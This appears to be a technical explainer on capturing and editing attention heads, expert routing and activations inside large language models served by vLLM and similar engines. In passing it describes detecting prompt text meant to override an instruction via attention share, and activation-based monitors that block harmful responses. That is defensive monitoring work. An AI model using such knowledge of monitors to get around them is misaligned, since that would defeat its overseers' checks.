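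The order of numbers within a rank can also differ, because many programs compute queries, keys and values with one combined matrix. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a common layout in NVIDIA's Megatron Core training library, which packs each key-value head together with the query heads that share it, while the Hugging Face format keeps three separate matrices. Suppose Llama runs on four ranks, with 32 query heads and two key-value heads on each. In the packed layout, rank 0 has query heads 0 to 15, then a key and a value, then query heads 16 to 31. Code written for a layout with all queries first would read the key at position 2,048 as query head 16.

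### Editing one head

The best place to edit a head is its output $o_i$, just before the output matrix $W^O$. PyTorch forward pre-hooks on the output projection work well for this because they run before the module and can replace its input. To remove head 77 on eight ranks, the hook sets positions 1,664 to 1,791 to zero on rank 4 and does nothing on the other ranks. To patch the head, it writes 128 numbers from another run into the same positions. Only one rank holds the head, so the all-reduce counts the edit once. If the hook doesn't check its rank, it will also edit heads 13, 29, 45, 61, 93, 109 and 125, which have the same local index on the other ranks.

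After $W^O$ it is too late, because the matrix adds the heads together. If $W^O_i$ is the set of 128 columns that belongs to head $i$, the block's output is

$$z = W^O[o_0; \dots; o_{127}] = \sum_{i=0}^{127} W^O_i\, o_i$$

Rank 4's partial output has the model's full width, as *BasisKV* (2026) describes. It is already a sum over 16 heads, and the all-reduce extends the sum to 128 heads. Each head's contribution can't be recovered from the sum alone. If two heads add 3 and 4 to a coordinate, the output has 7, which could also have come from 5 and 2.

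In DeepSeek-V3, the head outputs cannot be recovered from the block output. The heads produce 16,384 numbers per token and $W^O$ reduces them to 7,168, so many different sets of head outputs give the same block output. In Llama, $W^O$ has 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs. If the matrix is invertible, a researcher could in principle solve for the head outputs, but the calculation could greatly magnify the rounding errors in a 16-bit output. Saving the input to $W^O$ is much easier. Rank 4 can compute head 77's contribution to the residual stream, $W^O_{77}\,o_{77}$, by itself.

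Editing a key or value has a wider effect than editing an output. In Llama, it changes 16 heads at once. If the edit happens before the engine writes to the KV cache, every later token that attends to the edited token will also use the edited key or value.

### Why the attention pattern is missing

A head's attention pattern is the table of weights it gives to earlier tokens, with one row for each token in the prompt. Inference engines usually compute attention with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that does several steps without writing intermediate results to main GPU memory. The best-known fused attention kernel is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022.

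For one query $q$, the kernel reads the keys and values in blocks and computes a score $x_s = q \cdot k_s / \sqrt{128}$ for each token $s$ in the block. It keeps only the largest score so far ($m$), a running sum of exponentials ($\ell$) and a running weighted sum of values ($a$). For each new block $B$, it updates them as follows:

$$m' = \max\!\left(m, \max_{s \in B} x_s\right), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{s \in B} e^{x_s-m'}, \qquad a' = e^{m-m'}a + \sum_{s \in B} e^{x_s-m'}v_s$$

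After the last block, the head's output is $a/\ell$. A token's weight depends on the final $\ell$, but by then the kernel has discarded the token's score. Suppose the exponentials in the first block are 1 and 3, and the second block has a single 4 (ignoring the correction for $m$). After the first block, the first token's weight appears to be 1/4. Its true weight is 1/8, but the kernel never computes that weight separately.

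A hook can capture the kernel's inputs and outputs, but nothing in between. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* confirms that neither vLLM's built-in extraction nor ProjectDMX's own tool, DMI, can capture attention scores or patterns without a change to the kernel. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, DMI's developers, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), got patterns from the small model Qwen3-0.6B by switching to "eager" attention, the slower method that writes the whole table to memory. In a 17-token prompt, they found a head that attended from each repeated name to its first occurrence.

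Eager attention runs out of memory on long prompts with large models. With 32,000 tokens, the attention patterns of 16 Llama heads take 33 GB at two bytes per attention weight. At 16-bit precision on two nodes, the model's parameters take about 51 GB of each 80 GB GPU, so even one layer's patterns don't fit.

### Recomputing attention for chosen heads

The alternative is to save the kernel's inputs and redo the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights) later, for only the heads of interest:

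1. Capture the queries and keys exactly as they enter the kernel. By then the model has rotated them to encode each token's position, and some models have also normalised them. Anyone who captures them earlier has to repeat those steps.
2. Use the mapping to find the head's rank, its query and the key-value head it shares. Both are on the same rank, so this usually takes no communication between ranks.
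3. Gather the keys of all earlier tokens. If the engine processed the prompt in chunks, they come from several captures. If it reused a cached prefix from an earlier request, the hook never ran on those tokens, and the keys have to come from the KV cache.
4. For each token $t$, compute the scores for tokens up to and including $t$, and apply the softmax.
5. Multiply the weights by the values and compare the result with the head output that the engine produced. If they differ by more than rounding, something in the earlier steps is wrong.

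*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a tool that runs inside vLLM. One of its examples lists 41 heads in layers 6 to 19 of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and saves only the last token's query. The example uses the saved queries to compute how much of the heads' attention goes to the original instruction, since a low share can be a sign that the prompt contains text meant to override it.

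The saving is large because a pattern grows with the square of the prompt's length, and queries and keys grow in proportion to it. For Llama 3.1 405B, 32,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the sizes are:

| What to store | One head | One layer | All 126 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pattern | 2.05 GB | 262 GB | 33 TB |
| All queries and keys | 16.4 MB | 1.11 GB | 140 GB |
| Last token's query and all keys | 8.2 MB | 65.6 MB | 8.3 GB |

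A layer's queries and keys take $(128 + 8) \times 128 \times 32{,}000 \times 2$ bytes, and its full attention pattern takes $128 \times 32{,}000^2 \times 2$ bytes, or 235 times as much. Below 136 tokens the pattern is smaller, so eager attention is a reasonable choice for short prompts.

In tests on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, Yu and colleagues found that hooks capturing queries and keys slightly changed the output at 16-bit precision, because they stopped the compiler from merging neighbouring operations. Hooks on values and head outputs left the output bit-for-bit identical.

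A researcher can also edit the recomputed pattern, for example by setting one weight to zero, then multiply the new weights by the values and write the result over the head's output before $W^O$. This has to happen during the run, so the hook needs the values as well as the queries and keys.

### Latent attention in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has no shared key-value heads of Llama's kind. Its multi-head latent attention instead compresses each token's keys and values for all heads into one short vector, the latent. If $u_t$ is the attention block's input for token $t$, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* defines

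$$c_t = W^{DKV}u_t, \qquad k_{t,i} = W^{UK}_i c_t, \qquad v_{t,i} = W^{UV}_i c_t, \qquad k^R_t = \mathrm{RoPE}(W^{KR}u_t)$$

The latent $c_t$ has 512 numbers, and the model normalises it before use. The key $k_{t,i}$ and value $v_{t,i}$ of head $i$ have 128 numbers each. RoPE is the rotation that encodes the token's position, and $k^R_t$ is a separate 64-number key that carries this information for all heads. Each head also has a query in two parts, $q_{t,i}$ and $q^R_{t,i}$, which the model computes from a query latent of 1,536 numbers. The score is

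$$x_{t,s,i} = \frac{q_{t,i}\cdot k_{s,i} + q^R_{t,i}\cdot k^R_s}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

The cache stores only $c_t$ and $k^R_t$, which together are 576 numbers per token per layer. Storing full keys and values for 128 heads would take 32,768.

While generating text, the model would have to expand the latents of all earlier tokens for each new one. With 32,000 tokens in the cache, that means about a billion numbers per layer. A rearrangement avoids this:

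$$q_{t,i}\cdot \left(W^{UK}_i c_s\right) = \left((W^{UK}_i)^{\top} q_{t,i}\right)\cdot c_s, \qquad o_{t,i} = \sum_s a_{t,s,i} W^{UV}_i c_s = W^{UV}_i \sum_s a_{t,s,i}\, c_s$$

Here $a_{t,s,i}$ is the attention weight. The first equation moves the key matrix to the query, so the engine converts one query per head and compares it directly with the cached latents. The second averages the latents, then applies the value matrix once. Engineers say the query and output sides "absorb" the two matrices.

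*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) explains why position must be encoded in a separate key. The first equation works only if there is no rotation between $q_{t,i}$ and $W^{UK}_i$. A rotation would make the combined matrix depend on the distance between the two tokens, so the same converted query couldn't be used for the whole cache.

The expanded and absorbed methods are "functionally equivalent" (Yüzügüler, Çelik and colleagues, 2025, *TyphoonMLA*), but they produce different intermediate values for a hook to capture. vLLM's *mla_attention* generally uses the expanded method for prompts and the absorbed one for generation, and relies on the scheduler's label to tell the two apart. A hook on per-head keys may therefore work on the prompt but capture nothing during generation. *TyphoonMLA* combines both methods in one kernel for requests that begin with the same text.

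| For head $i$ | Reading the prompt | Generating | How to reconstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key of token $s$ | 192 numbers | Never computed | $W^{UK}_i c_s$, followed by $k^R_s$ |
| Value of token $s$ | 128 numbers | Never computed | $W^{UV}_i c_s$ |
| Query | 192 numbers | 192, then converted to 576 | Capture it before the conversion |
| Attention weights | Not stored | Not stored | Softmax of the scores |
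| Output | 128 numbers | 512, then 128 | Apply $W^{UV}_i$ to the averaged latent |

The last row assumes that the engine applies $W^{UV}_i$ as a separate step. If an engine instead merges it with $W^O$ in advance, the 128-number output never appears during generation.

Latent attention makes the keys harder to access but reduces the data needed to recompute attention. A researcher can rebuild every head's queries and keys from the two latents and the position key. For 32,000 tokens, the latents and position key take 135 MB per layer, or 8.2 GB for all 61 layers, compared with 1.11 GB per layer for Llama.

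Tensor parallelism splits $W^{UK}$ and $W^{UV}$ by head, but every head needs the whole latent, so each rank has to keep a full copy (*Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, 2025). A hook can therefore capture latents from one rank, but an edit has to run on every rank, and it changes the keys and values of all 128 heads. To change the value of token $s$ by $\delta$ for head $i$ alone, a hook must instead add $a_{t,s,i}\,\delta$ to the head's output $o_{t,i}$ at each later token $t$, which requires recomputing the attention weight $a_{t,s,i}$.

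The same paper proposes grouped latent attention, a variant that gives each group of heads its own smaller latent so that different ranks can hold different latents. *TPLA* (2025) describes a two-GPU version. In a model built this way, the latent on one rank is no longer enough to reconstruct every head.

### Sparse attention in later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek's later models also limit which tokens a head can attend to. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds a small network, the indexer, that scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

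$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\right)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, which have their own queries $q^I$, keys $k^I$ and weights $w$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 6.4% of a 32,000-token context. All of its attention heads attend only to tokens in this same set.

Recomputing attention now also requires the list of selected tokens, because a softmax over the whole context would give weight to unselected tokens and too little to the selected ones. Storing the list takes up to 262 MB per layer for a 32,000-token prompt at four bytes per entry. Comparing runs also requires the list, because an edit at an early layer can change the selection at a later one, and a head may then lose a token for reasons unrelated to its own query.

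DeepSeek trained the indexer to match the main model's attention summed over all heads. A token that matters to only one head may therefore score low and drop out, which could affect heads with rare, specialised roles. Benchmark scores stayed close to those of the previous model, but a change in one head might not show up in them.

DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the absorbed method for its sparse attention, so per-head keys and values can be missing even while processing a prompt. For short prompts, DeepSeek switches to the expanded method, which is faster there, and masks the unselected tokens. The same hook could therefore work on a short test prompt but fail on a long one.

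In the next generation, the cache no longer has an entry for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer, one that merges a few tokens into each entry and selects among the entries, and one that merges many more and reads all the entries. In the larger model, V4-Pro, the first kind compresses at 4 to 1 and selects 1,024 entries, and the second compresses at 128 to 1, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that compress at 128 to 1. Only a short window of recent tokens stays uncompressed.

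For older text, a head's attention to a particular token is not well defined. In the 128-to-1 layers, each attention weight applies to 128 tokens together. In the other compressed layers, each entry draws on twice as many tokens as the compression ratio suggests, because neighbouring entries overlap. The tokens are also mixed in different proportions for each number in the entry, so no single share of the attention weight can be assigned to a token.

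Two other changes in V4 affect code written for V3. Each head has a learned extra term in the softmax's denominator, so its attention weights add up to less than one. Code that recomputes the weights without this term will overstate them all. The output projection now has two stages. In V4-Pro, the first stage mixes the 128 heads in 16 groups of eight and reduces each group to 1,024 numbers. A hook on the input to the final matrix therefore captures groups, and has to be placed before the first stage to capture individual heads.

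*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further by sharing cache entries between layers. Some layers reuse an earlier layer's entries, and some also reuse its selection, although every layer computes its own queries. Editing a shared entry affects every layer that reads it. In the upper 20 of the model's 40 layers, the long-range entries come from the output of layer 20, so the model can run those layers on only the last few tokens of the prompt. A probe at layer 30 would find no activation for a word in the middle of a long prompt. A researcher could force the upper layers to run on every token, but the model wouldn't have used the extra activations to produce its answer.

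## Reading expert choices and expert outputs

In Llama, head 77 is on the same rank for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects different experts for different tokens, so the location of an expert's output changes from token to token. Recording which experts ran takes little data, but recording what each one contributed takes thousands of times more. A fast engine also often adds the contributions together before any hook can run.

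### One token through an MoE layer

DeepSeek-V3 can run on eight ranks, where each rank handles its own requests and holds a full copy of the attention weights and 32 of the 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. vLLM recommends expert parallelism for serving DeepSeek models at scale, partly because tensor parallelism would duplicate the attention latents on every rank.

Suppose a token's request is on rank 2. That rank has the token's normalised vector $u$, and its copy of the router computes all 256 scores $s_i$. The other ranks don't have these scores. Under plain tensor parallelism, every rank has $u$, so every rank has the scores. Some engines gather the tokens of all ranks before routing, and then every rank scores every token.

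The router doesn't simply take the eight highest totals of score and bias. It treats the experts as eight groups of 32 and does the following:

1. In each group, it adds up the two highest values of $s_i + b_i$.
2. It keeps the four groups with the highest sums.
3. Within those four groups, it selects the eight experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$.

DeepSeek-AI added this rule to limit network traffic during training, when each group was on a separate node. The rule is part of the model, so it applies on any hardware. It can exclude the highest-scoring expert in the layer. Suppose one expert has a total of 0.9 and the next best in its group has 0.1, while four other groups each have two experts at 0.6. The first group's sum is 1.0 and each of the other four has a sum of 1.2, so the router drops the expert with 0.9.

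Say the router selects experts 5, 17, 40, 41, 60, 130, 131 and 250, which belong to four groups. (The eight experts in the earlier dispatch example belong to six groups, so DeepSeek-V3 could never select that set.) Rank 2 then computes the gates, which the released model also multiplies by its routed scaling factor of 2.5:

$$g_i = 2.5\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in C} s_j}$$

Dispatch sends $u$ to ranks 0, 1, 4 and 7. DeepSeek's own software sends it at 8 bits to reduce traffic, so the experts work from a slightly rounded copy. After the experts have run, the combine step adds up their outputs according to the gates, and the layer adds the shared expert's output to the result, as Red Hat (2025) describes. For this one token, the ranks hold the following:

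| Step | Rank 2 | Ranks 0, 1, 4 and 7 | Ranks 3, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | $u$ and 256 scores | Nothing | Nothing |
| Selection | 8 expert numbers and 8 gates | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dispatch | $u$ | A copy of $u$ | Nothing |
| Expert computation | Shared expert's output | 2, 3, 2 and 1 expert outputs | Nothing |
| Combine | Weighted sum of the 8 outputs | Nothing new | Nothing |

Some engines multiply each expert's output by its gate on the expert's rank before sending it back, and others do so on rank 2 afterwards. A researcher who captures an "expert output" has to find out whether it already includes the gate.

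Matching a captured output to its token is also hard. If each rank is processing 100 tokens, the layer has 800 tokens and 6,400 token-expert pairs, or 25 tokens per expert on average. An expert's 25 tokens may come from all eight ranks. The engine usually sorts the tokens arriving at each rank by expert, so each expert can process its tokens in one matrix multiplication. The example token then appears three times on rank 1, once each for experts 40, 41 and 60. Its row in each expert's block depends on which other tokens went to that expert.

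The rows don't include a request number or a position in the prompt. The engine keeps index tables to return each output to the right place, and a hook on rank 1 must use the same tables to identify a row. Some rows may also be padding or left over from an earlier batch. On rank 2, before dispatch or after combine, the tokens are in their original order.

### Scores, choices, gates and outputs

"Routing data" can mean any of four things, and they answer different questions.

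Router scores show how close each unselected expert came to running. To reproduce the selection from these scores, a researcher also needs the router's biases and group rule.

The indices of the chosen experts show only which experts were selected. The gates also give each chosen expert's relative weight, but they can't be converted back into scores. For example, each gate is 2.5/8 whether all eight chosen experts score 0.1 or all eight score 0.9.

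The weighted output $g_i E_i(u)$ is what the expert adds to the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, explain why neither the selection nor the gate can stand in for it. Selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and its output could still be close to zero. They therefore measure an expert's activity as

$$g_i\,\lVert E_i(u) \rVert_2$$

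which is the length of the vector that the expert adds. If one expert has a gate of 0.3 and an output of length 2, its contribution has length 0.6. An expert with a gate of 0.1 and an output of length 12 contributes twice as much, although the gates alone would rank it lower.

Herbst and colleagues used this measure to identify what individual experts do. For each expert, they took the 20 passages with the highest activity on any single token. From these, a language model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's role. A second model then used the description to distinguish ten new passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. They did this for every expert in 14 layers across three models. Most descriptions got an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no missed passages and no false alarms.

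Length has its own limits as a measure, because two long outputs can cancel each other out, and a long vector can point in a direction that hardly affects the next word. Herbst and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each expert's output directly raised the score of a particular word. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for idioms should respond at the second "the" and raise the score of "room".

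The paper tested 30 experts of the small model OLMoE-1B-7B, each on 20 prompts written for it. In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer by how much it helped the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so any expert that runs and helps the target word at all is in the top eight. Ranking first is much stronger evidence. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on prompts written for other experts. The paper calls this evidence causal, but the test didn't remove or change any expert.

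Herbst and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3 because it was too large for their GPUs. They expect their findings to hold for it because its routing is similarly sparse, but it is sparser than any model they tested. It runs about 3% of its routed experts on each token, compared with about 6% for their sparsest model.

### How much data each kind takes

With eight routed experts in each of 58 MoE layers, DeepSeek-V3 makes 464 expert choices per token. The sizes below use two bytes for expert numbers and vectors, and four for scores and gates:

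| What to record | Values per token | Size per token | Size for 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen expert numbers | 464 | 0.9 KB | 3.7 MB |
| Gates | 464 | 1.9 KB | 7.4 MB |
| Router scores | 14,848 | 59 KB | 238 MB |
| MoE block inputs $u$ | 415,744 | 0.83 MB | 3.3 GB |
| Separate expert outputs | 3,325,952 | 6.7 MB | 26.6 GB |

The separate outputs take up 7,168 times as much space as the expert numbers, because each choice has an output vector with 7,168 values. The activity measure of Herbst and colleagues needs only the length of each vector. Storing these lengths takes 1.9 KB per token at four bytes each, but they have to be computed while the separate outputs still exist.

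A researcher can avoid this by saving $u$ on the token's own rank, along with the expert numbers and gates, and computing $E_i(u)$ later from the model's weights (the table's fourth row). This takes an eighth of the space, because one input replaces eight outputs. One layer's routed experts take up 22.5 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a single GPU can do the work one layer at a time. To check the result, the researcher can weight the recomputed outputs by their gates, sum them, add the shared expert's output and compare the total with the block output from the original run. Some difference is normal if the engine rounded $u$ before dispatch or stored the experts' weights at lower precision.

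### Why a hook on one expert often fails

In simple PyTorch code, each expert is a module, and a hook on expert 40 works as it would on any feed-forward network. Fast engines instead pack all of a rank's experts into a few large tensors. With DeepSeek-V3 on eight ranks, one tensor of shape $32 \times 4{,}096 \times 7{,}168$ holds the gate and up matrices of 32 experts, and another of shape $32 \times 7{,}168 \times 2{,}048$ holds their down matrices.

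A fused kernel then computes all of these experts together. Expert 40 has no separate module, so a forward hook can't be attached to it alone. A hook on the whole layer runs only after the kernel has finished. By then, rank 1 may already have added the weighted outputs of experts 40, 41 and 60 into one vector, and their separate values may never have reached main GPU memory.

Some kernels, which vLLM calls monolithic, also do the routing. They take the router's raw scores and return the finished result, so even the IDs of the chosen experts are missing unless the kernel writes them out separately. In newer versions, the fused computation can also include the shared expert, which hides its separate output. vLLM's release notes for v0.29.0 list this change for DeepSeek-V4.

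According to Red Hat, older MoE models had few enough experts to use one fused kernel with tensor parallelism, but the move to hundreds of experts spread over many ranks has led to a "combinatorial explosion" of execution strategies and kernel variants. A hook that depends on the internals of one variant may therefore fail when the GPU, number format or layout changes. Recomputing outputs from $u$ avoids most of this problem because every variant takes the same input.

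### Experts with several copies

Some experts get far more tokens than others, and the ranks that hold them slow down the other ranks. Engines can copy busy experts to other ranks to spread the load. Each expert then has one logical number, which identifies its weights, and a physical number for each place a copy is stored.

vLLM gives an example with two layers, four experts and three ranks, each with room for two copies:

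| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Experts 0 and 1 | Experts 2 and 3 | Experts 0 and 1 |
| Second layer | Experts 0 and 2 | Experts 0 and 1 | Experts 0 and 3 |

The six places in each layer have physical numbers 0 to 5, from left to right. Physical number 2 holds expert 2 in the first layer and expert 0 in the second. In the second layer, expert 0 has a copy on every rank. A hook that edits only the copy on rank 0 would change the output only for the tokens that the engine sent to that copy, so the hook has to run on all three copies. Each token uses only one of them, so the edit is still applied only once per token.

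A background worker in vLLM's load balancer can also move experts between ranks while the model is running, so a recording of physical expert 2 could start with one expert's data and continue with another's. A hook can prevent this by looking up the current physical-to-logical map at every pass and storing logical expert numbers.

The number of ranks may also change. *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM* (Alroy, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add or remove workers without restarting the engine, whereas earlier versions fixed the capacity at the start. If an engine went from eight ranks to 16 with experts in consecutive blocks, expert 40 would move from rank 1 to rank 2. For a controlled experiment, it is simplest to turn off both load balancing and elastic scaling.

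### How vLLM records expert choices

vLLM can return the chosen expert numbers along with its response. Its developers built this mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a separate training program replays the choices because, as NVIDIA's *Router Replay* explains, two valid routers can choose different experts for the same token. Interpretability researchers can use the same records.

vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes the design in version 0.21, which a user turns on with `--enable-return-routed-experts`. It works as follows:

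1. At startup, each GPU reserves a buffer for the expert numbers of every MoE layer and every token in the largest allowed batch. For DeepSeek-V3 and 8,192 tokens, this takes 7.6 MB at two bytes per number.
2. During a forward pass, each layer copies its expert numbers into its own part of the buffer. With a monolithic kernel, the kernel writes them there itself.
3. After the pass, the engine starts copying the buffer to pinned CPU memory. It uses a separate CUDA stream (a queue of GPU operations), so the next forward pass can begin at the same time.
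4. During the next pass, when the copy has finished, the CPU sorts the numbers by request and token position.
5. When the request finishes, the engine returns one array for the prompt and one for the generated tokens.

Each array has three dimensions, for tokens, MoE layers and chosen experts. With DeepSeek-V3, a 100-token prompt gives an array of 100 × 58 × 8. The model's first three layers are dense, so the first entry along the layer dimension is for its fourth layer. If one request produces several responses to the same prompt, the responses share one prompt array.

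In a tensor-parallel group, every rank reserves a buffer and writes its expert choices to it, but only rank 0 copies its buffer to the CPU. One copy is enough because all the ranks make the same choices. The other ranks still write to their buffers so that their CUDA graphs match rank 0's. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays without running the original Python code. The ranks have to carry out their shared communication steps together, so a mismatch between graphs can leave them waiting for each other forever.

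A replayed CUDA graph writes to the same memory addresses it used when the engine recorded it. vLLM therefore keeps the same buffer for the whole run and marks it to prevent replays from resetting it to zero. An earlier version used Python callbacks, which could return stale data after a replay. It also passed data through memory shared within one node, so it couldn't collect data from other nodes.

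vLLM measured a throughput loss of about 2% with 1,024 tokens of random input and 1,024 of output. Most of the loss comes from the small copy in every layer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was the same with and without recording. This low cost applies only to expert numbers. The feature doesn't return scores, gates or expert outputs.

Some layouts and settings don't work in version 0.21:

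- Sequence parallelism, because each rank routes only its share of the tokens and would record only those.
- The simple form of data-parallel dispatch that gathers all tokens before routing, because the gathered batch can be larger than the buffer.
- Pipeline parallelism, which the developers had not yet validated. The engine refuses to start with this combination.
- Asynchronous scheduling, in which the engine plans the next step before it has the latest token, because requests could end without their routing data.

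Records can also have gaps. If the engine interrupts a request to free memory and resumes it later, it loses the expert numbers collected so far, and the response has no array. For tokens from a cached prefix, the array has −1 instead of expert numbers. Researchers who need complete records can turn off prefix caching and leave enough memory to avoid interruptions.

### The newer capture code

vLLM's later capture code removes the first two restrictions. It compares the number of rows the router produced with the number of tokens on each rank to work out which tokens they belong to. For example, suppose four data-parallel groups of two ranks each have 100 tokens. If the router returns 400 rows, they cover all four groups, and the code keeps the 100 that belong to its own. If it returns 100, they are already the right ones. If it returns 50, sequence parallelism has divided the group's tokens,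 and the two ranks exchange their halves. There is also a case for gathered rows with padding. If no case fits, the code stops with an error instead of saving data under the wrong request.

The new version also stores expert numbers by their place in the KV cache, so a request that reuses a cached prefix can get the routing data for that prefix. For models with up to 256 experts, this long-term store uses one byte per number, or 464 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V3. It can still grow to several gigabytes because it has to cover the whole cache.

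Empty entries contain zeros, which is a drawback because 0 is also a valid expert number. DeepSeek-V3 always routes a token to eight different experts in each MoE layer, so eight zeros for a token in one layer mean that data is missing. The last generated token has no routing data because the model hasn't processed it as input yet.

The code attaches to the router, or to the fused kernel if the kernel does the routing. It gives an error for monolithic kernels that can't return the expert choices. Like the older version, it can't capture expert outputs.

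Support for recording expert choices under pipeline parallelism is still uncertain. The notes for *v0.29.0*, a much later release than 0.21, list a fix for silent data corruption under pipeline parallelism and a change to how routing data for prompts is returned, but they don't include support for using the two features together. The combination matters for DeepSeek-V3 at 16-bit precision, which needs at least three nodes of H100s. A team that wants to record expert choices at that precision should test the combination first, or spread the experts over all the nodes instead of splitting the model by layer.

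### What routers respond to

Studies from 2026 suggest that most experts don't specialize in one topic, such as medicine or law, which makes a list of expert numbers harder to interpret.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single topic, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were random. The average was 11.3 groups in a layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a layer of OLMoE, which is closer to random than to a single topic.

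Lasy and colleagues suggest that load balancing during training is one cause. A batch may cover only a few topics, but training still pushes the router to use all the experts evenly, so tokens on the same topic have to go to different experts. Their method may also explain part of the result, because they assigned each feature to at most one expert, which could separate related features and make each expert's set look more varied.

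Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They look at the passages where an expert contributes most, while *RouterInterp* looks at when the router selects it. The two studies seem to conflict, but both could be right if an expert runs on many kinds of text and makes a large contribution to only a few. Testing this would require routing data and the length of each expert's output vector from the same run.

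Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributes inside the experts of six models. The measure combines the neuron's activation, the expert's gate and the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the output. They picked the top 6.25% of neurons for each of several domains, such as medicine and code. Two samples shared 58–74% of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 15–24% if they came from different domains.

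These specialised neurons are spread over experts that also serve other domains. The router sends somewhat more of a domain's tokens to the experts that hold many of its neurons. In five of the six models, these experts' share of the tokens was 14 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for others, and in the sixth it was less than 4 points higher. A list of the chosen experts therefore indicates the domain only roughly. Recording every neuron in those experts would show more, and would take about 1.9 MB per token for DeepSeek-V3.

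Expert choices also depend on earlier experts. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier block outputs, a researcher can divide a routing decision into contributions from those blocks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for four models in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*. MoE layers usually contributed more to later routing than attention layers did, and some components influenced routing in many later layers. Editing one expert's output can therefore change which experts run later, so expert choices recorded before the edit may not match those in the edited run.

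## Capturing activations without stalling an inference engine

vLLM can record expert choices cheaply because they take up so little space. The residual streams of all layers take up nearly a thousand times as much, and researchers usually read them with Python hooks. In a production engine such a hook often never runs, and forcing it to run can cut throughput by more than half.

### Why a hook may never fire

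In a notebook, Python starts each GPU operation in turn, and PyTorch checks for hooks whenever it calls a module. Many of these operations are so short that the GPU finishes one before the CPU has started the next. Engines avoid this delay with CUDA graphs. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) describes how vLLM records these graphs at startup during a dummy forward pass, once for each batch size. When real requests arrive, vLLM replays a recording that fits the batch, using the recorded tensor shapes and memory addresses.

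Replaying a recorded GPU graph doesn't run any Python, so a hook attached before the recording runs only while vLLM records, on filler input. The failure is easy to miss because the list of captured activations isn't empty. A hook that copies each activation to the CPU and waits for the copy can't be recorded, because a graph can't contain an operation that synchronises the CPU and GPU (*RoCoKV* (2026)).

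Edits fail differently. If a hook adds a vector $v$ while vLLM is recording a graph, the graph repeats the addition for every request, reading $v$ from the address it had during recording. If the program has since freed that memory, the replay adds whatever is there now, a problem *PreFT* (2026) calls "stale results".

Compilation can also prevent capture. If PyTorch's compiler has merged two operations, the value between them may never reach the GPU's main memory, so a hook can't read it.

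Whether a hook runs can also depend on other users. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* lists a setting that records graphs only for batches in which every request is generating text. With that setting on and compilation off, a hook runs on a prompt and stops running when generation begins. If another user's prompt then joins the batch, vLLM runs that pass without a graph and the hook runs again, so the gaps in the capture depend on traffic.

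### Eager execution, built-in copies and static buffers

The simplest fix is eager execution, which turns off graphs and compilation so that Python starts every operation. All hooks then work as they do in a notebook. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown with a system that reads activations in vLLM to block harmful responses. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the system kept 35–49% of normal throughput with a Python hook and at least 96% with the capture compiled into the model.

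*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports a similar gap for steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The time between tokens rose by 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens, another research library, but by only 1.2% with the paper's own system. The slowdown is probably smaller for a model of 405 billion parameters, because its operations keep the GPU busy for longer, but neither paper measured this. For a few hundred prompts, eager execution is often sensible anyway.

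An engine can also interrupt a graph just to run the hook. In SGLang, another inference engine, a developer can mark a function so that recording stops before it and resumes after it, with Python running in the gap, according to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026). Each gap takes time, and Blum and colleagues report that EasySteer, a steering tool for vLLM, loses up to 39% of throughput when it splits the graph this way.

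Capturing activations at close to full speed requires the copy to be a GPU operation inside the graphs that vLLM records and replays. Zhang and colleagues replace the chosen module's forward function before vLLM records these graphs. Every replay then copies the new data into a buffer at a fixed address, as happens when vLLM records expert choices. The engine has to use the data or move it out of the buffer before the next pass overwrites it.

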